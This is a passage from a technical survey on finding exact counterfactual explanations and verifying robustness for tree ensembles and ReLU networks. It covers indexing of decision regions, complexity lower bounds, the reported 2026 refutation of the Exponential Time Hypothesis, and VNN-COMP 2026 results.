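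The percentages also depend heavily on how the test is set up. In Parmentier and Vidal's experiments, none of the nearest alternatives for the credit card data were plausible, compared with 70% in the table. For Spambase, all of them were, compared with 50%. That earlier study had only 20 queries per dataset, restricted changes to age and sex, and used a simpler version of the outlier score. The percentages also depend on the cutoff, which both studies set so that the isolation forest counts 10% of its own training examples as outliers.

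Requiring alternatives to be plausible can make them much more distant. In the 2021 experiments, it raised the average distance from 0.03 to 0.56 on the credit card data and from 0.09 to 1.13 on German Credit, but the average stayed at 0.01 on Online News. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not really a trade-off, because a nearby target doesn't help an applicant if it misleads her.

In *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada stay close to real data with less computation by searching only the regions of constant score that contain data points. There are at most as many of these regions as data points, so the search is fast even for large forests. But the nearest alternative may be in a region without data points, so the distance they find is only an upper bound on the decision distance.

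## Indexing decision regions for repeated queries

The exact methods for tree ensembles described so far start a new search for every applicant, even though the model stays the same. A lender that has to explain thousands of refusals could do part of the work once and reuse it. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues first extract every region in which the ensemble's decision is constant and store these regions in a searchable tree. Each query is then a branch-and-bound search for the nearest region with the desired decision.

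### Extracting the boxes once

The lender's model from the previous section has nine combinations of income and savings intervals. If we merge neighbours with the same decision, five boxes are enough, and three of them lead to approval:

- **Box A:** income above 50, any savings
- **Box B:** income from 40 to 50, savings above 6
- **Box C:** income up to 40, savings above 18

Cutting the input space at every threshold of a real ensemble would create far too many boxes. Khouna and colleagues instead use a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest into one decision tree with the same decision for every input. The leaves of this tree are the boxes. One version of the method minimizes the number of boxes but needs a lot of time and memory. Khouna and colleagues chose a faster version that can produce more boxes, because the extra boxes slow queries only moderately.

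The distance from an input x to a box has a simple formula. If the box runs from aₖ to bₖ in feature k, the change needed in that feature is

δₖ = max(0, aₖ − xₖ, xₖ − bₖ),

which is zero if xₖ is already between the limits. Adding these changes gives the L1 distance, and L2 and L∞ combine them as before. To get the nearest point in the box, we move each feature that is out of range to its closest limit. For the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 4, box B requires changes of 10 and 2, so its L1 distance is 12. Boxes A and C are at distances 20 and 14. As before, the applicant must go a tiny step past each threshold.

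A counterfactual map assigns every input to its nearest box with the desired decision. Khouna and colleagues store only the boxes and find the nearest one when a query arrives. They don't compute the whole map in advance as a division of the input space into zones, because under L2 the borders between zones can be curved, which makes them awkward to store.

### Searching the index

We can measure the distance to all three approval boxes in the example, but a real model can have more than a million. Khouna and colleagues build one tree for each decision. Each node represents a group of boxes and stores their bounding box, the smallest box that contains them all. The distance from x to the bounding box is a lower bound on the distance to each box in the group.

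The search visits nodes in best-first order, starting from the root. At a leaf, it measures the distance to each box and updates the incumbent. At any other node, it queues the children whose lower bounds are below the incumbent's distance. It stops when no node in the queue has a bound below that distance.

Suppose one leaf holds box A and the other holds boxes B and C. The bounding box of B and C covers incomes up to 50 and savings above 6, so it is 2 away from our applicant. The search opens this leaf first and finds box B at distance 12. It then stops because box A is farther away, at distance 20. The same tree can be reused for an applicant with an income of 48 and savings of 2. Box A is 2 away from her and the other leaf is 4 away, so the search stops without measuring B or C.

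As in any branch-and-bound search, the answer is optimal because the bounds are valid. Each box lies inside the bounding box of every group it belongs to, so it can't be closer to the query than that bounding box is. The search doesn't need to bound the classifier's output, because the extraction has already determined the decision in every box.

Each query can use a different distance function without any change to the tree. If an applicant can't raise her income, putting a large enough weight on income changes makes box C the answer. Retraining the model creates more work, since the lender would have to extract the boxes again.

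### Origins in nearest-neighbour search

Finding the closest of many stored points is an older problem, known as nearest-neighbour search. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing k-Nearest Neighbors* (Fukunaga and Narendra, 1975) sorted the points into groups and used the triangle inequality to discard whole groups. For example, if the centre of a group is 10 away from the query and all the group's points are within 3 of the centre, none of them can be closer than 7 to the query. The algorithm typically computed 61 distances on average, instead of one for every stored point.

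*Multidimensional Binary Search Trees Used for Associative Searching* (Bentley, 1975) introduced the k-d tree, where k is the number of features. Each level of the tree splits the points by one feature, taking the features in turn, so every node corresponds to a box. *An Algorithm for Finding Best Matches in Logarithmic Expected Time* (Friedman, Bentley and Finkel, 1975) improved the tree by splitting each node at the median of the feature with the widest spread. The search skips a node if its box is farther from the query than the best point found so far. Counterfactual maps use the same pruning test.

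Friedman and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of features, the expected search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The time grows much faster with the number of features. They calculated that under L∞, a search with k features examines at least about 2ᵏ points on average, because the region it checks is about as wide as one of the smallest boxes and usually overlaps two of them along each dimension. In a test with 16,000 points and L2 distance, the search examined about 100 points with four features and about 1,200 with eight.

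Counterfactual maps store boxes instead of points. Guttman, in *R-Trees*, had already designed an index for objects with a size, such as those in maps and computer-aided design. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also suggested a tree of bounding boxes to speed up their search over regions that contain data points.

### When the index pays for itself

Khouna and colleagues compared their index with OCEAN, the MILP method, on random forests of 100 trees with up to five levels of splits. They used five datasets and 1,000 queries for each forest. The last column is calculated from their average times.

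| Dataset | Building the index | 1,000 queries with the index | Setting up OCEAN | 1,000 queries with OCEAN | Queries needed for the index to be faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 5.0 s | 619 s | 1 |
| FICO | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | 5.9 s | 1,273 s | 1 |
| Pima Diabetes | 467 s | 32.1 s | 13.9 s | 42,983 s | 11 |
| Seeds | 120 s | 8.5 s | 2.9 s | 5,069 s | 24 |
| Breast Cancer | 557 s | 45.2 s | 3.0 s | 1,143 s | 505 |

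On Breast Cancer, building the index takes 554 seconds longer than setting up OCEAN but saves about 1.1 seconds per query, so the index takes less total time after about 505 queries. On Pima Diabetes, it saves 43 seconds per query and takes less total time after 11 queries. The index answers a Breast Cancer query 25 times as fast as OCEAN, but because of the build time, it only halves the total time for 1,000 queries. A hospital that needs to explain a few dozen Breast Cancer predictions would be better off with OCEAN, unless it needs each answer immediately.

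The comparison counts OCEAN's set-up only once per model. This removes the main disadvantage that OCEAN had against the constraint-programming method CPCF in the previous section.

Pruning works very well on these datasets. The Breast Cancer index has about 2.5 million nodes and takes up 1.8 gigabytes, but an average query visits about 2,700 of them, or 0.1%. On Pima Diabetes, an average query visits about 700 of 4.5 million nodes. The COMPAS index has only 280 nodes, probably because its features are all categorical or binary and so can be split in few places.

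### How far heuristics are from the optimum

Exact distances also make it possible to measure the errors of faster methods. Khouna and colleagues tested four heuristics on the same forests:

- LIRE, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, searches only regions that contain data points.
- EECE looks for changes suggested by the leaves of individual trees, and also considers LIRE's regions.
- DiCE, in the version tested here, samples possible changes without using the structure of the trees.
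- Feature Tweaking changes the input so that it follows a different path through one tree.

The table gives each method's average distance as a multiple of the optimum and, in brackets, the share of queries for which it found no valid counterfactual. LIRE and EECE always found one.

| Dataset | LIRE | EECE | DiCE | Feature Tweaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 (15.1%) | 1.0 (41.4%) |
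| FICO | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 (16.6%) | 1.0 (63.0%) |
| Pima Diabetes | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 (1.0%) | 3.2 (79.3%) |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 (1.0%) | 1.9 (78.5%) |
| Breast Cancer | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 (2.2%) | 1.6 (93.2%) |

The distances for DiCE and Feature Tweaking exclude the queries on which they failed, so Feature Tweaking's 1.6 on Breast Cancer covers only 7% of the queries. With five trees instead of 100, it failed on fewer queries (69%), but its average distance was worse, at 2.4 times the optimum. It probably looks better on the larger forests because only the easy queries are left in the average.

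The errors are largest on Pima Diabetes, Seeds and Breast Cancer, which have test sets of only about 40 to 150 inputs. Khouna and colleagues used randomly sampled inputs to bring the number of queries up to 1,000, so most of the queries on these datasets did not come from real data. The average error on real inputs could be quite different.

Heuristics don't always save time. DiCE took longer than OCEAN on COMPAS, FICO and Breast Cancer. LIRE was faster than the index on every dataset except FICO and needs much less preparation when there are many regions.

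### The number of regions

An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a forest of T trees with L leaves each has up to Lᵀ combinations of leaves. Many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the possible ones by adding one tree at a time and keeping only the combinations that still contained an input. On several small datasets, the count passed a million after a handful of trees. They concluded that an exhaustive search would be intractable unless the forest was impractically small.

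Khouna and colleagues nevertheless extracted complete sets of boxes from forests of 100 trees. They limited the trees to at most 12 levels, whereas Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada grew theirs in full, to an average depth of 9 to 49 depending on the dataset. They also didn't need a separate box for every combination of leaves, because neighbouring combinations often lead to the same decision.

Building the index still takes a long time for large forests. On the Breast Cancer dataset, with up to ten levels per tree, it took about 10 minutes for 100 trees and 110 minutes for 1,000. The average query time stayed close to 35 milliseconds, which suggests that the number of boxes hardly changed and that most of the extra build time was spent checking more trees for each box. Every feature in this dataset is a whole number from 1 to 10, so additional trees soon run out of new thresholds, a limit that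 doesn't apply to continuous features.

### Stopping the extraction early

To reduce the preparation time, Khouna and colleagues developed a budgeted variant, CF-Maps(B), which stops after extracting a chosen number of boxes. It starts with the whole input space as one box and tries to certify that the ensemble makes the same decision everywhere in it. For each rival decision, it finds the proposed decision's smallest lead among the leaves of each tree that inputs in the box can reach, then adds up these leads. If the total is positive for every rival, it certifies the box. Otherwise, it splits the box at one of the ensemble's thresholds and tries again. It gives priority to boxes that contain training data.

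When the budget runs out, the remaining boxes are unresolved, and the method stores them in a tree of their own. Each query then uses two distances:

- U is the distance to the nearest certified box with the desired decision. This box provides a valid counterfactual, so the decision distance for that target is at most U.
- L is the distance to the nearest unresolved box. Any closer counterfactual that the extraction missed must be in an unresolved box, so it can't be nearer than L.

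The optimal distance is therefore at least min(U, L) and at most U. If U ≤ L, the counterfactual is optimal, even though the extraction never finished.

Suppose the lender's budget is three boxes. The method certifies box A, box C, and the rejections with income up to 40 and savings up to 18, but leaves all incomes from 40 to 50 unresolved. For the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 4, box C gives U = 14 and the unresolved box gives L = 10, so the optimal distance is between 10 and 14. We found earlier that it is 12. For an applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 16, the nearest point in box C is certainly optimal, because it is 2 away and the unresolved box is 20 away.

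With a budget of one million boxes, every counterfactual in the tests was certified optimal. On Breast Cancer with 1,000 trees, preparation time fell by 97.3%, from 6,633 to 180 seconds. The budgeted variant gave no benefit on COMPAS and FICO, where full extraction was already quick, and on FICO it took several times as long as full extraction.

The effect of this choice on the result is clear at smaller budgets. The table gives the share of queries with a certified optimum for 100 trees with up to ten levels.

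| Dataset | 10,000 boxes | 100,000 boxes | 1,000,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 7.8% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Pima Diabetes | 0.8% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Seeds | 28.6% | 100% | 100% |

An answer without a certificate can still be close to optimal. With 10,000 boxes, the counterfactuals for Seeds were on average 1% farther than the optimum, although the method could prove optimality for fewer than a third of them. On Pima Diabetes, they were 72% farther. Khouna and colleagues point out that no fixed budget guarantees a certificate, because the number of boxes needed depends on the shape of the ensemble's decision regions.

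### Spatial indexes in high dimension

Research on nearest-neighbour search suggests that the pruning may work less well with many more features. *A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Weber, Schek and Blott, 1998) analyses indexes that group nearby points. Suppose such an index holds a million points with 100 features each. Halving the range of every feature once would create about 10³⁰ parts, nearly all of them empty. If the index stores about 100 points per block, it can split only about 14 of the features, and each block covers the full range of the other 86. Adding features therefore moves the nearest point farther from the query without moving the blocks farther away, so the search has to open more blocks, and eventually all of them.

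A simple scan reads the data in order. Weber and colleagues assumed that this is five times as fast on a disk as jumping between blocks, so an index that opens more than 20% of its blocks would be slower than a scan. They calculated that this happens above about 18 features for a million points spread evenly at random. In their experiments, which included features extracted from 50,000 real images, the tree indexes became slower than a scan above about ten features.

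Pruning also requires some candidates to be clearly farther away than others. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999) that, under broad conditions, the distances from a query to its nearest and farthest points become almost equal as the number of features grows. Among a million evenly spread points, the farthest was around ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. The effect does not occur if the data vary in only a few directions, or if the points form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

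These results are for points, and results for boxes may be better. Reaching a box requires no change in any feature whose full range it covers, so a box that limits only five of 50 features can still be close to the query. But the experiments by Khouna and colleagues don't test this, because their datasets have only 6 to 10 features, or 7 to 23 once each category has its own yes-or-no variable. The three with large indexes have only seven, eight and nine. The experiments don't include Spambase, which has 57 features and which both OCEAN and CPCF handled in the previous section.

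Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing every new index with a plain scan. Scanning all the boxes may be competitive on the data of Khouna and colleagues, although they dismiss it as impractical. According to Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, a laptop can scan a million boxes with 100 features in less than a second. If the time is proportional to the number of features, nine features would take less than a tenth of a second, compared with 45 milliseconds for an indexed query on Breast Cancer. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different machines and programs.

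Both approaches need the extraction, so a scan would not help with it. With many continuous features and deep trees, the number of boxes would probably become unmanageable before pruning stopped working.

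## Why the worst case grows exponentially

An exact search can finish in seconds on one problem and take longer than the age of the universe on another of the same size. Researchers give several explanations, which are easy to confuse. Counting boxes shows only how a search behaves when it prunes badly. Hardness proofs cover every algorithm, but they rule out fast ones only under unproven assumptions. Lower bounds on the size of search trees need no such assumptions, but they apply only to particular ways of splitting and bounding.

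### Counting boxes

Halving every side of a box once splits it into 2ᵈ smaller boxes, where d is the number of features. That is 1,024 boxes for ten features and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Within each of these boxes, every pixel can still vary over half of its original range.

A search creates all of these boxes only if it never discards any. If it keeps an average of g of the two halves from each split, it has gᵏ open boxes after k levels.

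| Halves that survive each split, on average | Open boxes after 784 levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³⁶ |
| 1.1 | 3 × 10³² |
| 1.01 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 1 |

To avoid exponential growth, the search therefore has to prune one half of almost every split, not just most of them, or close whole branches early.

Some problems need no splits. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, interval arithmetic bounds it exactly, so a single bound determines whether any image within a given L∞ radius gets a different decision, however many pixels there are. The number of combinations of neuron states can also overstate the work required. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had an average of 121 unstable neurons, which allows about 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver needed fewer than two subproblems on average.

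### Clusters of small boxes around the optimum

Even a search that prunes well can spend a long time close to the answer, processing many tiny boxes. Specialists in global optimisation call this the cluster problem.

We can see this growth in the earlier example with the rule "approve if xy is at least 12", the input (1, 1) and L1 distance. Suppose the search has already found the nearest approval, at x = y = √12, and only has to prove that nothing is closer. It can't discard a box whose lowest corner is closer to the input than this optimum and whose highest corner is an approval. There are 23 such boxes if the sides are 0.109, 45 if they are 0.027, and 87 if they are 0.007. The number roughly doubles each time the sides shrink to a quarter.

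The line of points at the optimal distance touches the curve xy = 12 at the optimum and separates from it slowly. At a small distance s along the line from the optimum, the gap is proportional to s². A box of width w can span the gap as long as s² is at most about w, so s is at most about √w. A stretch of length √w contains about √w / w = 1/√w boxes.

With d features, the line becomes a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the number of boxes grows like w^(−(d−1)/2). Reducing the side length w to a quarter doubles the number of boxes for two features and multiplies it by 512 for ten.

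Minimising a smooth score has the same problem in all d directions. Suppose the score rises by s² at a distance s from its minimum, and the bound on a box of width w can be too low by w. The search then can't discard boxes within √w of the minimum. If w is 0.01, that distance is 0.1, or ten box widths. With two features, this region contains about 300 boxes, and with ten it contains about 25 billion. In general, the number grows like (√w / w)ᵈ = w^(−d/2).

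A verifier avoids the worst clustering if it only has to compare the score with a threshold. If the minimum is 0.05 above the threshold, the bound on every box narrower than 0.05 is tight enough, and the splitting stops. Clustering is most severe when the minimum is very close to the threshold or when the user wants the exact minimum.

Sharper bounds also help. The error of the centred form, described earlier, shrinks with the square of the box width w, rather than with w itself. The search can then discard all boxes except those within about w of the minimum, so the number of remaining boxes no longer grows as they shrink. It can still grow exponentially with the number of features d, because 2ᵈ boxes meet at a corner and the minimum may be there.

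In the example, a bound that considers the score and the distance together closes all 45 boxes in the cluster at once. For positive numbers, x + y is at least 2√(xy). Every approved input therefore has x + y of at least 2√12, so its distance from (1, 1) is at least 2√12 − 2 ≈ 4.93.

This kind of clustering requires curvature. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and so does the set of points at a given L1 or L∞ distance. The gap between them normally grows in proportion to s, not s², so smaller boxes don't produce larger clusters.

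### A logical formula inside a classifier

An algorithm that doesn't use boxes could avoid both difficulties. Researchers show that every algorithm has hard cases by building a classifier that encodes a problem already known to be hard.

The usual choice is 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

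Each bracket is a clause with three variables, any of which can be negated, and every clause has to be true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. A ReLU network can represent such a formula as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first clause is false only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so its neuron is ReLU(c − a − b). The neuron for the second clause is ReLU(a + b − c − 1).
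3. Each input also gets a tent, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and rises to 0.5 in the middle. Without the tents, setting every input to 0.5 would make both clause neurons output 0, whether or not the formula could be satisfied.
4. The network adds up the clause neurons and m times the tents, where m is the number of clauses. It returns "satisfied" if this penalty is at most 0.5.

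An assignment that makes every clause true has a penalty of 0. If there is no such assignment, the penalty is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each input to the closer of 0 and 1 changes it by exactly the height of its tent, and each clause neuron changes by at most the total height of the tents. The m clause neurons together therefore change by at most m times that total, and the penalty already includes that amount. So the penalty before rounding is at least the number of false clauses after rounding.

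Suppose every feature of the given input is 0.5. The network classifies this input as "not satisfied", and an L∞ radius of 0.5 around it covers the whole input space. An alternative exists within that radius exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The network needs only 2n + m neurons, so any fast method for finding alternatives would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Tree ensembles can encode the same formula with one small tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables and outputs −1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the total is 0 only if every clause is true.

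### NP-completeness

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete.

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extended this result to finding an input within a given radius that changes the classifier's decision. Their result covers the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, with or without a target label, and also holds for the wider class of polynomial-time classifiers.

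If P ≠ NP, meaning that NP contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, then no algorithm can find alternatives in polynomial time for every ReLU network. Most mathematicians expect that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. The hard networks are built from formulas, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider whether training would ever produce them. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

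Some restricted classifiers are easy to check for robustness even in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 algorithm for classifiers that compare a degree-2 polynomial with a threshold. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and either finds an adversarial example or proves that the model is robust.

### Why a proof of robustness is harder to check

An alternative is its own certificate. Anyone can run the classifier on it and measure the distance, even if finding it took a week.

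The claim that no alternative exists has no such certificate in general. Marro and Lombardi show that proving this claim is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. If NP and coNP are different, as researchers widely believe, some networks are robust at an input but have no short proof of it in any format. A branch-and-bound search can supply its tree as a proof, but a checker must verify the bound for every pruned subproblem, and there may be millions.

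Finding the exact decision distance requires an input that changes the decision and a proof that no closer input does. A loan applicant can test a suggested change by submitting a new application, but she can't learn from the result whether a smaller change would have been enough.

Training a robust network is probably harder still. A network is robust at an input if every nearby input gets the same decision. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any weights make a ReLU network robust at even one input is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ. Most researchers expect such problems to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest this is one reason attackers so often break new defences.

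### Jeroslow's example

A lower bound on branch-and-bound itself doesn't require P ≠ NP. In 1974, Robert Jeroslow described a problem with an obvious answer that still forces the standard search to build an exponentially large tree. It asks for n variables, each 0 or 1, that satisfy

2(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) = n,

where n is odd. There is no solution, because the left side is even and the right side is odd.

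The search uses the standard relaxation, in which each variable can take any value from 0 to 1, and splits by fixing one variable at 0 or 1. It never finds an incumbent, so it can close a subproblem only when the relaxation has no solution. *U-Examples* (2026) gives a short proof that this takes many splits:

- The variables must add up to n/2. After fixing some of them, the search can still reach this sum with fractional values unless more than n/2 variables are fixed at 1 or more than n/2 are fixed at 0. For n = 5, if two variables are fixed at 1, the other three can add up to 0.5.
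- The search therefore can't close any subproblem with (n − 1)/2 or fewer fixed variables. It has to split all of them, and there are 2^((n+1)/2) − 1.
- The next level of the tree then contains 2^((n+1)/2) subproblems. Each is a leaf or has leaves below it, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves.

The actual tree is much larger than this bound. A branch closes exactly when one of the two values has appeared (n + 1)/2 times, so we can count the leaves. The count is the same whichever variable the search picks at each step.

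| n | Leaves guaranteed by the proof | Actual leaves | All assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 64 | 924 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 2,048 | 705,432 | 2,097,152 |
| 51 | 67,108,864 | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Splitting on the sum instead finishes the search with three subproblems. The sum of whole numbers is either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and both cases contradict a sum of n/2.

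The same difficulty can arise in a ReLU network. Consider a network with n inputs from 0 to 1 whose output is |2(x₁ + … + xₙ) − n| plus twice the sum of the tents from the 3-SAT encoding. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value. By the rounding argument, the output is never below 1. Suppose a verifier must prove that the output stays above 0.5, using the triangle relaxation and neuron splits.

Before a tent is split, its relaxed lower bound is 0 for every x, so fractional inputs don't raise the bound. Splitting the tent restricts x to one half of its range, where the relaxation is exact and the tent equals 0 only at x = 0 or x = 1. The relaxed output can therefore reach 0 under the same condition as before, and the search tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. Splitting the two ReLUs in the absolute value doesn't help, because both sides of each split still allow a sum of n/2.

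### More general splits

A search that can split on any weighted sum of variables solves Jeroslow's example easily, but it still needs exponentially many leaves on some other problems. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) cites a result that any such search needs at least 2ⁿ/n leaves to prove that a particular n-dimensional shape, the cross-polytope, contains no whole-number points.

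One description of the shape starts with all points whose coordinates are between 0 and 1, then adds an inequality for each of the 2ⁿ corners, requiring the point to be at least 0.5 away from that corner in L1 distance. Each inequality removes only its own corner. To close a leaf, the search needs a set of inequalities that contradict each other, and in n dimensions it never needs more than n + 1 of them. At least one must come from a split, since the centre of the shape satisfies all the original inequalities, so a leaf uses at most n corner inequalities. The proof must use every corner inequality somewhere, or the corner it removes would survive in some leaf. The proof therefore needs at least 2ⁿ/n leaves.

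This example is less damaging than it looks, because writing down the problem already takes 2ⁿ inequalities. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) found the first comparable bound for problems with a short description in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*. The number of subproblems grows roughly like 2^(L^(1/12)), where L is the length of the description. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows very slowly. For a description a trillion symbols long, L^(1/12) is only 10. They also prove that branch-and-bound with general splits very probably needs huge trees for certain random logical formulas, so the difficulty isn't limited to specially constructed problems.

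### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT encoding needs one input per variable, so the problem may no longer be hard when the number of inputs is small. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer changes state along a line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of states for 100 neurons. A verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each.

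For a network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions is at most about n^((ℓ−1)d). This bound is polynomial in n if ℓ and d are fixed, but for an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, it is about 10⁵¹.

The running time would be much shorter if d affected only a separate factor. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰, whereas 2ᵈ × n is about a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time that is a polynomial in the problem's size multiplied by any function of d alone. Some hard problems about networks have this property. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a ReLU layer gives every input a different output is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable.

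Verification probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameter is the input dimension. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether any input makes a network's output positive is W[1]-hard in that parameter, even with one hidden layer. A fixed-parameter algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in the class W[1], which most researchers consider impossible.

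Their proof encodes a clique problem. Given a graph whose nodes are divided into k colours, the task is to find one node of each colour such that every two of them are connected. The network has only one input per colour, whose value selects a node. The nodes have numbers such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, chosen so that every pair has a different sum, so the sum a neuron receives from two inputs identifies the pair of nodes they represent. If the clique exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, one for each node and each connection. Otherwise, the maximum is at least 1 lower.

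Adding layers makes the problem hard for higher complexity classes (W[2], W[3] and so on). If there is no limit on the number of layers, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

Froese and colleagues also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method, because the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of n. ETH is widely believed but unproven.

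### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would also be true if the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took, for example, 2^√n steps.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that counts all the satisfying assignments, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n). The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually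 falls below cn for every positive c. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, is also refuted, because it implies ETH.

The table shows what this means for the results in this section.

| Result | Assumption needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an alternative within a radius is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete | None | Stands |
| Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Assumption still open |
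| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | None | Stands |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable | Assumption no longer follows from ETH, but its refutation doesn't disprove it |
| Verification with n inputs takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case | ETH | Lost its support |
| Listing all regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Lost its support |
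| Jeroslow's example and the bounds for general splits | None | Stand |

Froese and colleagues' argument for listing regions relies on a bound for finding cliques, which in turn relied on ETH. The bound has lost that support but may still be true. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that nobody knows a method for finding large cliques that is significantly faster than trying all groups. The bounds on search trees don't depend on how hard the problem is for other algorithms, so even a proof that P = NP would not make Jeroslow's tree any smaller.

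The new algorithm doesn't make verification faster either. Fortnow explains that it doesn't speed up many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic would probably add too many as well.

OpenAI's algorithm isn't practical even for 3-SAT. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers based on conflict learning.

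Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker hypothesis that complexity theorists may adopt instead in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^c) steps. If this holds for c = 0.5, 10,000 variables would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The 3-SAT encoding has one input per variable, so the same estimate would apply to verifying a network with 10,000 inputs in the worst case.

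## Which problems are solved in practice

Although some problems take exponential time, current verifiers solve most of the problems that researchers give them, often within minutes. The best evidence is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner in July 2026, α,β-CROWN, correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It got one wrong and left 208 open, 190 of which came from five sets of problems, all about image classifiers.

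### How the competition works

A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which the tool must prove the property or return a counterexample. Related problems form a benchmark, and whoever proposes the benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. A benchmark of 200 problems therefore allows less than two minutes per problem on average, so "unsolved" means unsolved in a short time on one machine.

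Teams choose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has many processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU and fewer processors. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which means a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Teams get no extra points for speed.

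The 2025 edition had the same machines and scoring. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones with fewer votes. α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

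The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and solved 56 fewer problems than the winner. PyRAT scored 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726. Vibecheck was a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

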